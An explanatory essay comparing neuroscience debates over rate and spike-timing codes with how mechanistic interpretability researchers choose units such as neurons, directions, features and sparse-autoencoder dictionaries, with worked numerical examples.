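# What the neural coding debates teach about choosing units of interpretability

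## What is a neural code, and what is a unit of interpretability?

Neural coding is the branch of neuroscience that studies how the electrical activity of nerve cells carries information. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, try to explain what an artificial neural network does by examining its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. A recording from a brain, or a printout of the numbers inside a network, contains far more detail than any explanation can use, so researchers in both fields have to choose which properties to base an explanation on. What they choose is the unit of the explanation. A neuroscientist may count a cell's impulses, note when they occur, or look at many cells together. An interpretability researcher may describe a network by its individual artificial neurons, by patterns across many of them, or by larger components.

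Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that the two fields have developed in similar ways. Neuroscientists first studied single cells that respond selectively to things such as faces, then the joint activity of populations, and then how later stages of the brain use that activity. Research on artificial vision networks repeated much of this sequence. It started with units that respond to recognisable objects, and later work showed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task.

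### Spikes, firing rates and codes

Most neurons signal to one another with spikes, brief all-or-none electrical pulses that travel along the cell's output fibre, the axon. Spikes differ slightly in duration, height and shape, but neuroscientists usually ignore these differences because, as *Thermodynamic Formalism in Neuronal Dynamics and Spike Train Statistics* explains, spikes are similar enough to treat as identical events. The field's raw data, the spike train, is a list of the times at which a neuron fired, so it already depends on a choice about what to leave out.

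The firing rate reduces the list to one number. A neuron that fires n spikes in T seconds has a rate of n/T. A tuning curve plots the average rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of a bar on a screen. A cell in the primary visual cortex typically fires most for one orientation and less for orientations further from it. deCharms and Zador (2000) list parallel cases in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*: cells in the auditory cortex have a preferred sound frequency, and cells in the motor cortex have a preferred direction for a planned reach.

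deCharms and Zador define a neural code as a system of rules and mechanisms by which a signal carries information. A narrower definition is more useful for choosing units. A code is a claim about which differences between activity patterns matter and which ones can go. *Time Is of the Essence* states the coding problem in nearly these terms, as the task of finding which aspects of neuronal activity convey distinctions that serve an informational function.

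Suppose one 100-millisecond spike train has spikes at 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds, and another has spikes at 10, 60 and 90. Under a rate code with a 100-millisecond window, they are the same message because each contains three spikes, though they may be different messages under a timing code. With 50-millisecond windows, the counts are 3 and 0 for the first train and 1 and 2 for the second, so a rate code also distinguishes them. A claim about rate is therefore incomplete without a specified window, which is why deCharms and Zador call the line between rate and timing "principled but arbitrary".

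Information theory turns such claims into something measurable. Encoding is the dependence of activity on a stimulus or other variable, and the usual measure of it is the mutual information between the stimulus S and the response R:

I(S; R) = Σ P(s, r) log₂ [P(s | r) / P(s)]

The sum runs over all pairs of stimulus and response. It is zero when the response leaves the odds of each stimulus unchanged. *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code* (Eyherabide and Samengo, 2018) describes the standard test of a candidate code, which is to compute the information in the full response, drop one property, and compute it again. Suppose two stimuli are equally likely and a neuron always fires three spikes, early for one stimulus and late for the other. The spike count and the delay to the first spike together carry one bit. The delay alone also carries one bit, so for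 this neuron and these stimuli the count, which carries nothing on its own, can be dropped without losing information.

The test is harder to apply to properties that exist only across many trials, such as the correlation between two cells. There is no single obvious way to delete a correlation, and Eyherabide and Samengo show that its measured importance often depends on the method used.

### Encoding and readout

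Activity can carry information about a variable without that information affecting the rest of the system. deCharms and Zador illustrate this with two imaginary neurons that receive the same input and respond identically to visual motion, but one has no axon. That neuron can't pass its information to the rest of the brain, so only an experimenter with an electrode can learn anything from it. deCharms and Zador call the information a neuron carries its content, and the effect on the rest of the brain its function. The more common terms are encoding, for what the activity depends on, and readout, for how later parts of the system use it.

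Readout can also change while encoding stays the same. In another of their examples, a neuron responds in detail to complex sounds, but while the animal sleeps, it uses the neuron's signal only to detect any loud noise and startle.

The converse case matters at least as much to interpretability researchers. deCharms and Zador imagine a pacemaker neuron that keeps a circuit synchronised by firing ten times a second, whatever the animal sees or does. Silencing it would wreck the circuit's behaviour, even though its spikes carry no information about the stimulus or the response. Damage after removal therefore shows that a part is necessary, but doesn't establish that it represents anything.

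### Activation vectors, lengths and directions

An artificial neuron computes a number, usually by adding up weighted inputs and passing the sum through a simple non-linear function. For a given input, the numbers from one layer of neurons form an activation vector. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector at each layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which attention heads and multilayer perceptrons add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. The attention heads move information between tokens, and the perceptrons transform each token's vector separately. These networks have no spikes to time, but researchers still have to decide which geometric differences between activation vectors to discard.

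If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, its activation vector is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one that keeps only the direction. The projection of (3, 4) onto another unit direction, such as (0.8, 0.6), is how far it extends along that direction. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives a projection of 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8.

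| What the observer keeps | Value for (3, 4) | Other vectors with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 | (5, 0) and (−3, −4) |
| Direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (6, 8) and (0.3, 0.4) |
| Largest entry and its position | 4, second place | (1, 4) and (−2, 4) |
| Projection onto (0.8, 0.6) | 4.8 | (6, 0) and (0, 8) |

Recording only a vector's length loses the difference between (3, 4) and its opposite, (-3, -4), while recording only its direction loses the difference between a faint activation and one twenty times as strong. Keeping only the largest entry turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), which shortens it from 5 to 4, rotates it by about 37 degrees and halves its projection onto (0.8, 0.6). The arithmetic doesn't show whether any of these losses matters, because that depends on what the rest of the network does with the vector.

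The word "magnitude" is also ambiguous here. It can mean the length of the whole vector, which is 5, or the size of the coefficient along one direction of interest, which is 4.8. The vector (6, 0) is longer than (3, 4) but has the same coefficient along that direction.

Another weakness of the third row of the table is that it depends on the choice of axes. If we turn the axes so that the first one lies along (0.6, 0.8), the same vector becomes (5, 0), and its largest entry now preserves everything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when such a turn is harmless. If the network's next step acts on each entry separately, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero (a function called ReLU), the axes form what the paper calls a privileged basis. The hidden neurons of a multilayer perceptron have one, but the residual stream does not, since an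 engineer could rotate it, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and obtain a network that computes the same function. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single hidden neuron represents, but there is no more reason to study an individual entry of the residual stream than any other direction in it.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise the point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that a claim about a representation has to specify which changes count as changes of description only. Their example is a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues of how language models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues subtracted one average activation from another to get a refusal vector, which they used in two ways. When they added the vector to a model's activations, its length affected the result. Before removing the activations' component along the vector,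 they scaled the vector to length one, so only its orientation mattered. Both operations work, but "the refusal direction" names a different object in each, and the two objects differ as much as the first two rows of the table.

### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

Interpretability researchers use the word feature for a proposed unit of representation, usually a direction with a coefficient that measures how strongly it is present for a given input. The word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent),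 and further evidence is needed to show whether the subspace means anything. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect its expression, so their definition includes encoding and readout.

The modern form of the linear representation hypothesis comes from Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and have directions W₁, W₂, …, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The features may be complicated, non-linear functions of the input, as long as the step from features to activations is linear. One reason to expect this is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single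 step. For graded properties such as loudness or redness, the coefficient tends to track how strongly the property is present, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, that networks represent all their features as directions, and a weak form, that they represent some of them this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit this distinction to Smith and point out that one convincing counterexample would refute the strong form. Several candidates exist, including days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a single success confirms it regardless of how many failures there are. Most papers rely on the weak form, but it doesn't show whether the particular feature under study is a direction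 in that model and at that layer.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A plane can contain at most two directions at right angles to each other, and the space of vectors with d entries can contain at most d. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more than d features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with d.

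Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important in directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

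Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present with strength 1, its two neighbours have values of about 0.31 and the other two features about −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, but the small positive ones remain as interference unless the network also subtracts a threshold. This is tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because then two of them seldom occur together and their interference seldom adds up.

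Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The paper gives an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

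If features do overlap in this way, a researcher needs some means of separating them. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector x from a learned dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ is the coefficient of feature i for this input. The dictionary contains more directions than the layer has neurons, but only a few of the fᵢ are non-zero for any one input. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Barez and colleagues explain that without the restriction to length one, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They concentrated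 on a dictionary of 4,096 features, and their largest had 131,072.

Suppose the vector is (3, 4), the offset is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first direction plus four times the second rebuilds the vector exactly, with coefficients that sum to 7. Five times the third also rebuilds it exactly, with a sum of 5. The penalty selects the description that uses only the third direction because its sum is smaller. Nothing in the vector itself favors that description, and the network that produced the vector may use either description or neither. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Individual features can also change from one training run of the autoencoder to the next.

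### The candidate units

Researchers mostly use two tools, probes and interventions, to connect a proposed unit to a network's behaviour. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a variable from activations. A linear probe computes a projection like the 4.8 above and compares it with a threshold. An intervention changes internal activity so that researchers can see what changes downstream. The two tools correspond roughly to encoding and readout, and Joshi and colleagues keep them strictly apart. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If altering the layer changes how often the model refuses, the result holds for the conditions tested, and refusal may also arise elsewhere.

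Probes and interventions use different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers. Yao and colleagues prove this in general, and a small example shows why. Stretching the first axis of the two-neuron layer by a factor of two turns (3, 4) into (6, 4). A probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) must then change to (0.4, 0.6) to keep its output at 4.8. A vector (0.8, 0.6) that a researcher adds to the activations must instead change to (1.6, 0.6) to have the same effect as before, so the two lists, which were identical before the stretch, now point in different directions.

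*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) classifies interpretability research by the unit researchers intervene on. It calls these units mediators because they stand between input and output in a causal chain. It measures a unit's importance by its indirect effect, which is how much some output, such as the probability of a word, changes when a researcher sets the unit to another value. That value may be zero, the unit's average over many inputs, or its value on a different input.

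| Unit | What it is | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer or submodule | The whole activation vector at one point | Few to test; a good starting place | Holds many features at once, so an effect explains little |
| Neuron | One entry of the vector | Small, and researchers can test every one | Often polysemantic |
| Set of neurons | Several entries together | Can capture a concept spread over neurons | n neurons form 2ⁿ sets, and polysemanticity remains |
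| Attention head | A component that moves information between tokens | Far fewer than neurons; often handles relations across tokens | Usually has several roles; other heads may compensate for its loss |
| Subspace | A plane or larger flat region at any angle to the neurons | Can hold abstractions that no neuron captures | Hard to find without labelled data or a prior hypothesis |
| Direction | A one-dimensional subspace | Often matches a single concept | Infinitely many exist, so the search needs an added tool |
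| Non-linear structure | A circle or other curved shape | Fits features that no single direction captures | Little studied so far |

The neurons, heads and layers in this table are parts of the network that a researcher can list. The directions and subspaces usually come from a classifier, an autoencoder or another procedure that the researcher applies to the network, and that procedure's assumptions can shape the result, as the sparsity penalty did for (3, 4).

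Circuits are another candidate unit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information as its edges. Researchers must still choose the nodes, so defining circuits does not settle which units to use.

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as an empirical hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed enough to justify this. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode task variables from population activity after excluding the individually selective neurons, a result that a researcher committed to single cells would have missed. But Bau and colleagues found single neurons in an image-generating network that control whether trees or windows appear in its pictures, so a blanket rule against single neurons would be wrong too. Hu and colleagues propose checking the neighbouring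 levels of description. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should ask whether the computation also exists in the wider population, and one who finds a population pattern should ask whether a few neurons or a local circuit would be enough to produce the behaviour.

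## Do neurons signal by how many spikes they fire or by when they fire them?

On 3 November 1925, Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman of Cambridge made the first recording of a single sensory neuron's activity. They put electrodes into a nerve from a frog's muscle, stretched the muscle, and cut strips away from it so that fewer and fewer neurons remained active (Garson, 2015, *The Birth of Information in the Brain*). The erratic trace on their photographic plate grew simpler until it became a regular beat. They reported in 1926 that a neuron's spikes have a fixed size and come more often when the stimulus is stronger. According to Bewick and Banks (2014), in *Mechanotransduction in the muscle spindle*, almost all neurons use this kind of frequency code to communicate over long distances.

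Adrian soon began to describe nerves in terms of information, messages and codes. Garson finds these words almost nowhere in Adrian's earlier work, and argues that they allowed physiologists to ask new questions, such as whether a neuron conveys the intensity of a stimulus by frequency alone. The frog experiment could not answer that question because, with a steady stimulus and regular firing, spike counts and spike times carry the same information. A neuron that fires every 20 milliseconds fires 50 times a second, so either number can be calculated from the other.

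Information theory later let physiologists quantify the alternatives. *The Limiting Information Capacity of a Neuronal Link* (MacKay and McCulloch, 1952) compared two codes that an engineer might use to send messages across a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The binary code divides time into slots as long as the shortest possible gap between spikes. Each slot either holds a spike or doesn't, which gives one bit per slot. In the interval code, the length of the gap since the previous spike carries the message. The paper assumed a minimum gap of 1 millisecond and a timing accuracy of 0.05 milliseconds. If gaps range from 1 to 2 milliseconds, there are 20 distinguishable lengths, so each spike carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Spikes then come every 1.5 milliseconds on average, so the link carries about 2.9 bits per millisecond, compared with 1 for the binary code. At a more typical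 50 spikes a second, with gaps from 4 to 36 milliseconds, there are 640 distinguishable lengths and each spike carries about 9.3 bits.

These figures are upper limits on what a synapse could carry. Both codes depend on when spikes occur, so the calculation does not compare rate with timing. MacKay and McCulloch cautiously concluded that efficiency gives no reason to expect the brain to use a binary code, and that the nervous system probably makes at least some use of the capacity in spike times.

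### Irregular firing in the cortex

Neurons in the cortex rarely fire as steadily as the frog's. In *Cortical Cells Should Fire Regularly, but Do Not*, Softky and Koch (1992) compared cortical recordings with standard models of single cells and found that the intervals between spikes varied far more than the models predicted. In a longer study the next year, they measured the variation in two visual areas of awake macaques. They used the variance of the spike count divided by its mean, and the coefficient of variation of the intervals (their standard deviation divided by their mean), corrected for changes in rate. A perfectly regular cell scores 0 on both measures, and a Poisson process, in which spikes occur at random around a given average rate, scores 1. Softky (1993) reports in *Irregularity in the cortical spike code* that almost all the cells were close to completely random.

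This was puzzling because a cortical cell receives thousands of inputs, and adding up many random inputs should average out their randomness. If a cell fired after every hundredth input spike and its inputs arrived at random, the intervals between its own spikes would have a coefficient of variation of 1/√100, or only 0.1.

*Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) recounts the exchange that followed. Softky and Koch proposed that cortical cells respond to inputs that coincide within about a millisecond, rather than summing inputs over long periods. If so, the exact times of spikes matter a great deal. Shadlen and Newsome answered that ordinary summation can also produce irregular firing if the average input stays below the cell's firing threshold, as happens when inhibition balances excitation. The cell then fires only when a fluctuation carries its input over the threshold, so random input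 produces random output. On their view, the irregularity is noise, and only averages over many spikes carry useful information.

A later experiment counted against part of this answer. In *Input synchrony and the irregular firing of cortical neurons* (1998), researchers injected artificial synaptic current into neurons in slices of cortex. They reported that independent inputs could not reproduce the irregular firing seen in the waking brain, but synchronous inputs could. Explaining why cells fire irregularly doesn't identify the code, however, because both a noisy cell and a precise cell with a rapidly changing message would fire irregularly.

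Spike times could carry the message only if the cell's own spike-generating machinery added little noise. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) tested this in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*. They used drugs to block the main synaptic receptors in slices of rat cortex so that other cells would not interfere, and injected current into one cell at a time through the recording electrode. They repeated the same stimulus, typically 20 to 25 times, and compared the responses.

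When a constant current lasted 0.9 seconds, the number of spikes hardly changed between repetitions, but their timing did. The standard deviation of spike times grew from about 0.6 milliseconds for the first spike to 31 for the last, because small errors in each interval accumulated. Mainen and Sejnowski then added random fluctuations like those synapses produce, using the same waveform each time. The spikes now occurred at nearly the same moments throughout the trial. In the most reliable responses from each of ten cells, nearly all spikes belonged to clusters with a standard deviation under 1 millisecond. Weaker fluctuations made the pattern less reliable, and slower ones made it less precise.

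The experiment removed the objection that cortical cells are too noisy to support a timing code, but it could not show that the brain uses one. Mainen and Sejnowski had bypassed the synapses, which are themselves unreliable, and they wrote that their finding did not prove that spike timing had any physiological significance. The choice of test stimulus can also mislead an experimenter. Someone who had injected only constant current would have found reliable spike counts but unreliable spike times, and might have concluded that these cells use a rate code.

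### Encoding window and encoding timescale

The debate was hard to settle partly because the two sides had no agreed way to distinguish a rate code from a timing code. Suppose a light flashes at irregular moments and a neuron fires one spike after each flash. We could call this a timing code because the spike times are precise and informative, but we could equally well describe it as a firing rate that rises and falls quickly.

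In 1995, Theunissen and Miller clarified the difference between rate and temporal codes by separating two durations. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* (Panzeri, Engel and Celotto, 2026) builds on their distinction. The encoding window is the stretch of the response that makes up one symbol of the code. For a constant stimulus, researchers estimate it as the shortest window that contains all the information the neuron provides. For a changing stimulus, it must also be shorter than the time over which the relevant feature changes. The encoding timescale is the coarsest time resolution at which researchers can measure the spikes without losing information. The code is temporal if the window is longer than the timescale, because the position of a spike within the window then matters. In the flash example, each flash has its own short window containing one spike, so the neuron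 has a rate code.

To find the timescale, researchers present each stimulus many times, divide the window into bins, and write each response as a list of spike counts, one per bin. They compute the mutual information between the stimuli and these lists, then merge neighbouring bins and compute it again. Merging can only discard information, so the mutual information either stays the same or falls. The timescale is the widest bin they can use before it falls.

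In a hypothetical example, two stimuli, A and B, are equally likely. Within a 100-millisecond window, a neuron always fires at 10 and 20 milliseconds for A, and at 60 and 70 milliseconds for B.

| Bin width | Response to A | Response to B | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |
| 50 ms | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1 bit |
| 25 ms | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 1 bit |

With a single bin, the response is 2 spikes for either stimulus, so the probability of A stays at ½ and the response provides log₂(½ / ½) = 0 bits of information. With 50-millisecond bins, the response identifies the stimulus, so the probability of the actual stimulus rises from ½ to 1 and the response provides log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit. Finer bins add nothing because identifying one of two equally likely stimuli takes only one bit. The encoding timescale is therefore 50 milliseconds, even though the spike times in this example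 vary by less than a millisecond.

The precision of a neuron's spikes is thus not the same as the timescale of its code. No code can be finer than the jitter of its spikes, but its timescale also depends on how far apart in time the responses to different stimuli are. If B evoked spikes at 13 and 23 milliseconds instead, bins of 50, 25, 10 or 5 milliseconds would give no information, but bins of 2 milliseconds would recover the whole bit. The same neuron could respond with the same precision in both cases. So Mainen and Sejnowski's result, by itself, is weak evidence about the timescale on which the cortex encodes anything.

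Whether spikes form a rate code or a timing code also depends on the window in which they are counted. Someone who knows when the stimulus appeared can count the spikes of the neuron in the table over just the first 15 milliseconds. That count is 1 for A and 0 for B, so it carries the full bit. The same spikes that form a timing code in a 100-millisecond window therefore form a rate code in a 15-millisecond one. Which description suits the brain depends partly on whether the receiving neurons have any signal that marks the start of the stimulus.

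Experimenters also never have enough trials. A window of 100 milliseconds with 1-millisecond bins allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of spikes and silences, so almost every trial yields a pattern that has not occurred before. A naive calculation then overestimates the information, because each pattern looks like a perfect sign of whichever stimulus happened to accompany it. *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain* (Rolls and Treves, 2011) describes an early and influential case. Optican and Richmond's group recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a region of the monkey brain that responds to objects and faces, and claimed that the temporal pattern of spikes carried nearly three times as much information as the count. Other researchers later traced the difference to limited sampling. Corrections for this bias exist, but Rolls and Treves consider comparisons reliable only when two or three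 numbers are enough to describe each response. In one study, the most detailed description, with 320 bins, was estimated to be the least informative, which is mathematically impossible for the true values.

### What the measurements show

Panzeri and colleagues collect estimates of the encoding timescale from the primary cortical area of each sense:

| Sense | Encoding timescale |
|---|---|
| Touch | 2–5 ms |
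| Hearing | 5–10 ms |
| Vision | 10–100 ms |
| Smell | 10–100 ms |
| Taste | Over 100 ms |

Neurons nearer the sense organs are more precise, with timescales from under 1 millisecond to a few milliseconds. The timescale also depends on the stimulus, and tends to be a few times shorter than the fastest changes in what the animal sees or hears. The numbers in the table therefore describe each sense under the stimuli that researchers used, not a fixed property of its neurons.

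The clearest case of a truly temporal code comes from rats' whiskers. Panzeri and colleagues deflected different whiskers and asked how well a neuron's response in the touch cortex identified which one had moved. A whisker's position on the snout is fixed, so the spikes could not simply be following a changing stimulus. The encoding window lasted 30 to 40 milliseconds, and the encoding timescale was 5 milliseconds. A neuron usually fired at most one spike in that window, so most of the information was in the delay before the first spike, known as its latency.

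A neuron can also encode different things at different timescales at once, which Panzeri and colleagues call multiplexing. Rolls and Treves mention an example from the primary visual cortex, where latency follows an image's contrast more closely and the number of spikes follows its orientation. For instance, a cell might fire early for high contrast and late for low, with four spikes for a vertical bar and two for a horizontal one. If all four combinations were equally likely, the cell would carry two bits, one in its latency and one in its spike count. Whether such a cell has a rate code or a timing code depends on which variable we are asking about, contrast or orientation.

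The case for rates is strongest for static images in the inferior temporal cortex. Rolls and Treves conclude that temporal codes there yield perhaps up to 10 per cent more information than the spike count over a well-chosen interval, and that most of the addition lies in the latency. A rate code can also be fast. The number of spikes in 20 milliseconds carried about 30 per cent of the information available from 400 milliseconds with spike times included. This speed matters because animals react quickly. The textbook chapter *Variability of Spike Trains and Neural Codes* from *Neuronal Dynamics* notes that a fly can change direction within 30 to 40 milliseconds of a new stimulus, by which time a receiving neuron has received only one or two spikes. That is too little time to average over a long interval, but the fly could still use a short count.

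Rolls and Treves also doubt that the brain can use latency under natural conditions, because an animal looking around has no experimenter to mark when a stimulus begins. Panzeri and colleagues reply that neurons could read latencies relative to one another, without an external clock. The objection is fair against any analysis that measures spike times from the start of the trial, and the reply shows only that a solution is possible.

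Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Rolls and Treves treat a count over 20 milliseconds as a fast rate code, but 20 milliseconds is within the 10 to 100 milliseconds that Panzeri and colleagues report as the timescale of visual encoding. A sequence of several such counts is a timing code if the window is 100 milliseconds long. The disagreement is also partly factual. Rolls and Treves found that the sequence adds little for static pictures late in the visual system, though they expect timing to contribute more in earlier visual areas and for stimuli that change, such as sounds. The two reviews mostly cover different ground, and neither set of results supports a conclusion about neurons in general.

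### Why random-looking spikes don't prove a rate code

*Combinatorial coding in neural populations* (Osborne, Palmer and colleagues, 2008) shows that when the firing rate changes over time, irregular firing is not evidence that spike timing is irrelevant. Many researchers had concluded from the irregularity Softky and Koch measured that timing could not matter. If cortical firing resembles a Poisson process, the rate at each moment almost completely describes the process that generates the spikes, and their exact times look random.

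In a variant of the earlier example, stimulus A makes the neuron fire at 40 spikes a second for the first 50 milliseconds and then silences it, while stimulus B does the reverse. The spikes are Poisson, so both stimuli produce the same distribution of counts over 100 milliseconds, with a mean of two, and the count carries no information about the stimulus. Yet a single spike is enough to identify the stimulus, because each one evokes spikes in only one half of the window. The neuron stays silent on e⁻² of trials, about 14 per cent, so the spike times carry about 0.86 bits.

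An experimenter can find a neuron's rate by averaging over many repetitions, but an animal has only one response to work with. Osborne and colleagues derive the general result that the probability of a particular average rate, given spikes at times t₁, t₂ and so on, depends on those times as well as on their number. The count is the best guide when the rate is constant, but not when it varies, because some arrangements of spikes are then more typical of high-rate responses than others.

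Osborne and colleagues studied 36 neurons from MT, a visual area that responds to motion. They measured each neuron's underlying rate by averaging over trials, then looked at 32-millisecond windows in single trials. In an example neuron, among windows with exactly two spikes, the underlying rate varied with when the spikes occurred in the window. This relationship persisted after they shuffled the trials separately within each 2-millisecond slice, which removes any influence of one spike on the next. The result is compatible with Rolls and Treves's favoured null hypothesis that spikes are random samples from a changing rate. Even if that hypothesis is true, spike times are evidence about the rate.

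Brette adds further reasons for caution. At a given average rate, spike trains with the random intervals of a Poisson process can carry the most information in their timing, so an efficient timing code would also look irregular. A response that varies between trials need not be noisy, since the animal's memory, attention and ongoing brain activity vary too. In the visual and auditory cortex, the activity of neighbouring cells on the same trial accounts for much of a neuron's apparent noise. Most theories of spike timing concern when neurons fire relative to one another, which can stay precise while the whole pattern shifts relative to the stimulus.

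### Brette's objection

Brette's main complaint is that researchers asked whether rates or spike times vary with the stimulus, which an outside observer can measure, when they should have asked which of the two has a causal role in the brain's activity. Blood oxygen in the visual cortex also varies with the orientation of a bar, and nobody concludes that the brain computes with blood oxygen. A tuning curve, which plots firing rate against a stimulus property such as orientation, likewise doesn't show that the brain computes with rates. Theories in which the brain computes with individual spikes also predict that rates will vary with the stimulus, since a neuron with more to process will usually fire more, so this correlation can't help us choose between the theories.

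He proposes testing instead whether a model of interacting spikes reduces to a model of interacting rates. One can let a neuron respond to incoming spike trains and measure its output rate, or measure the input rates and calculate the output rate from them. If the two results always agreed, spikes would be a detail of implementation, but the results sometimes differ. For example, a neuron might fire only when two inputs arrive within 2 milliseconds of each other. If both inputs fire ten times a second in step, the neuron fires ten times a second, but if one input always lags the other by 50 milliseconds, the neuron never fires. The input rates are the same in both cases, so no function of those rates can predict the output.

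The fluctuations that Shadlen and Newsome invoked make this problem harder to avoid. A cell driven by such fluctuations responds to the variance of its total input. For N similar inputs, the separate variances contribute an amount proportional to N, and the correlations contribute about cN², where c is the average correlation. With 10,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance, yet experimenters would ordinarily treat a correlation that small as zero. Theorists have derived rate models from spiking models for random networks with sparse connections and plenty of independent noise in each cell. Brette objects that real cortical networks meet neither condition.

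From this he concludes that the rate view is an ad hoc methodological postulate with virtually no empirical or theoretical support. The charge that it is ad hoc has some force. Rates are convenient, and many researchers adopted them before anyone had shown that they suffice. The claim that rates suffice also carries a heavier burden of proof than the claim that spike times sometimes matter. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis carries a similar burden.

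"Virtually no support" is an overstatement. The derivations for sparse random networks give the rate view theoretical support, although only for a restricted class of networks, and Brette accepts that a rate model seems adequate for a single neuron with independent inputs. The measurements in the inferior temporal cortex give it limited empirical support. They can't show that rates play the causal role, but a receiving neuron can't extract information that the spikes don't contain, so a finding that spike times add at most 10 per cent limits what timing could contribute there. This limit applies only to the timing of single cells relative to the stimulus, and not to the timing of spikes across cells, which most spike-based theories rely on. The rate view is better described as an approximation that holds under certain conditions, and much is still unknown about where in the brain those conditions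 hold.

Brette advises supporters of spike-based theories to build models good enough to replace the rate-based ones. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (Taylor, Zenke and colleagues, 2026) offers a recent example. Its network of spiking units, trained on natural films to predict the scene about 100 milliseconds ahead, developed latency coding like that of the retina. But the study compared prediction with compression as goals for the retina, so its result doesn't show that a model built from rates would have failed.

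Brette's objection also applies to the evidence for timing. By his standard, the 5-millisecond timescale in the whisker cortex is as much an observer's correlation as a tuning curve is. Panzeri and colleagues acknowledge that most of the work they review is observational, and that testing whether spike timing plays a causal role would require altering it precisely and measuring the effect on behaviour. Such experiments are difficult because neighbouring neurons often respond to a stimulus with different time courses, so a pulse that stimulates them all at once changes the information they carry unpredictably.

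## How did neuroscientists test which part of the signal the brain uses?

An animal may not use all the information an experimenter can find in its spikes. To learn what it does use, neuroscientists have altered recordings on a computer, compared recordings with what animals perceive, driven neurons in artificial patterns, and silenced or removed whole brain areas. Analyzing a recording can show which signals were available and which varied with the animal's success. Changing the neural activity itself is a stronger test, though the result may hold only for the kind of activity the experimenter produced.

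### Adding jitter to recorded spikes

The easiest test needs only a recording. The experimenter moves every spike earlier or later by a small random amount, called jitter, and calculates how much information about the stimulus remains. The jitter should be small compared with the encoding window, so that it changes where spikes fall in the window but not how many there are. If the information drops, experimenters usually infer that the neuron has a timing code.

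Neiman, Russell and Rowe (2011), in *Identifying Temporal Codes in Spontaneously Active Sensory Neurons*, showed that this inference is unsafe. They recorded from turtle neurons that carry balance signals from the inner ear and paddlefish neurons that serve the electric sense, while a weak stimulus varied slowly and at random. Jitter with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds did little to the information in the turtle neurons but reduced it much more in the paddlefish neurons. The paddlefish neurons were more sensitive because they fired more regularly, so the difference was not evidence that only the paddlefish had a timing code. When the researchers expressed the jitter as a multiple of the natural variation in each neuron's intervals between spikes, the difference nearly vanished. In both animals, more than half the information was gone by the time the jitter was as large as that variation.

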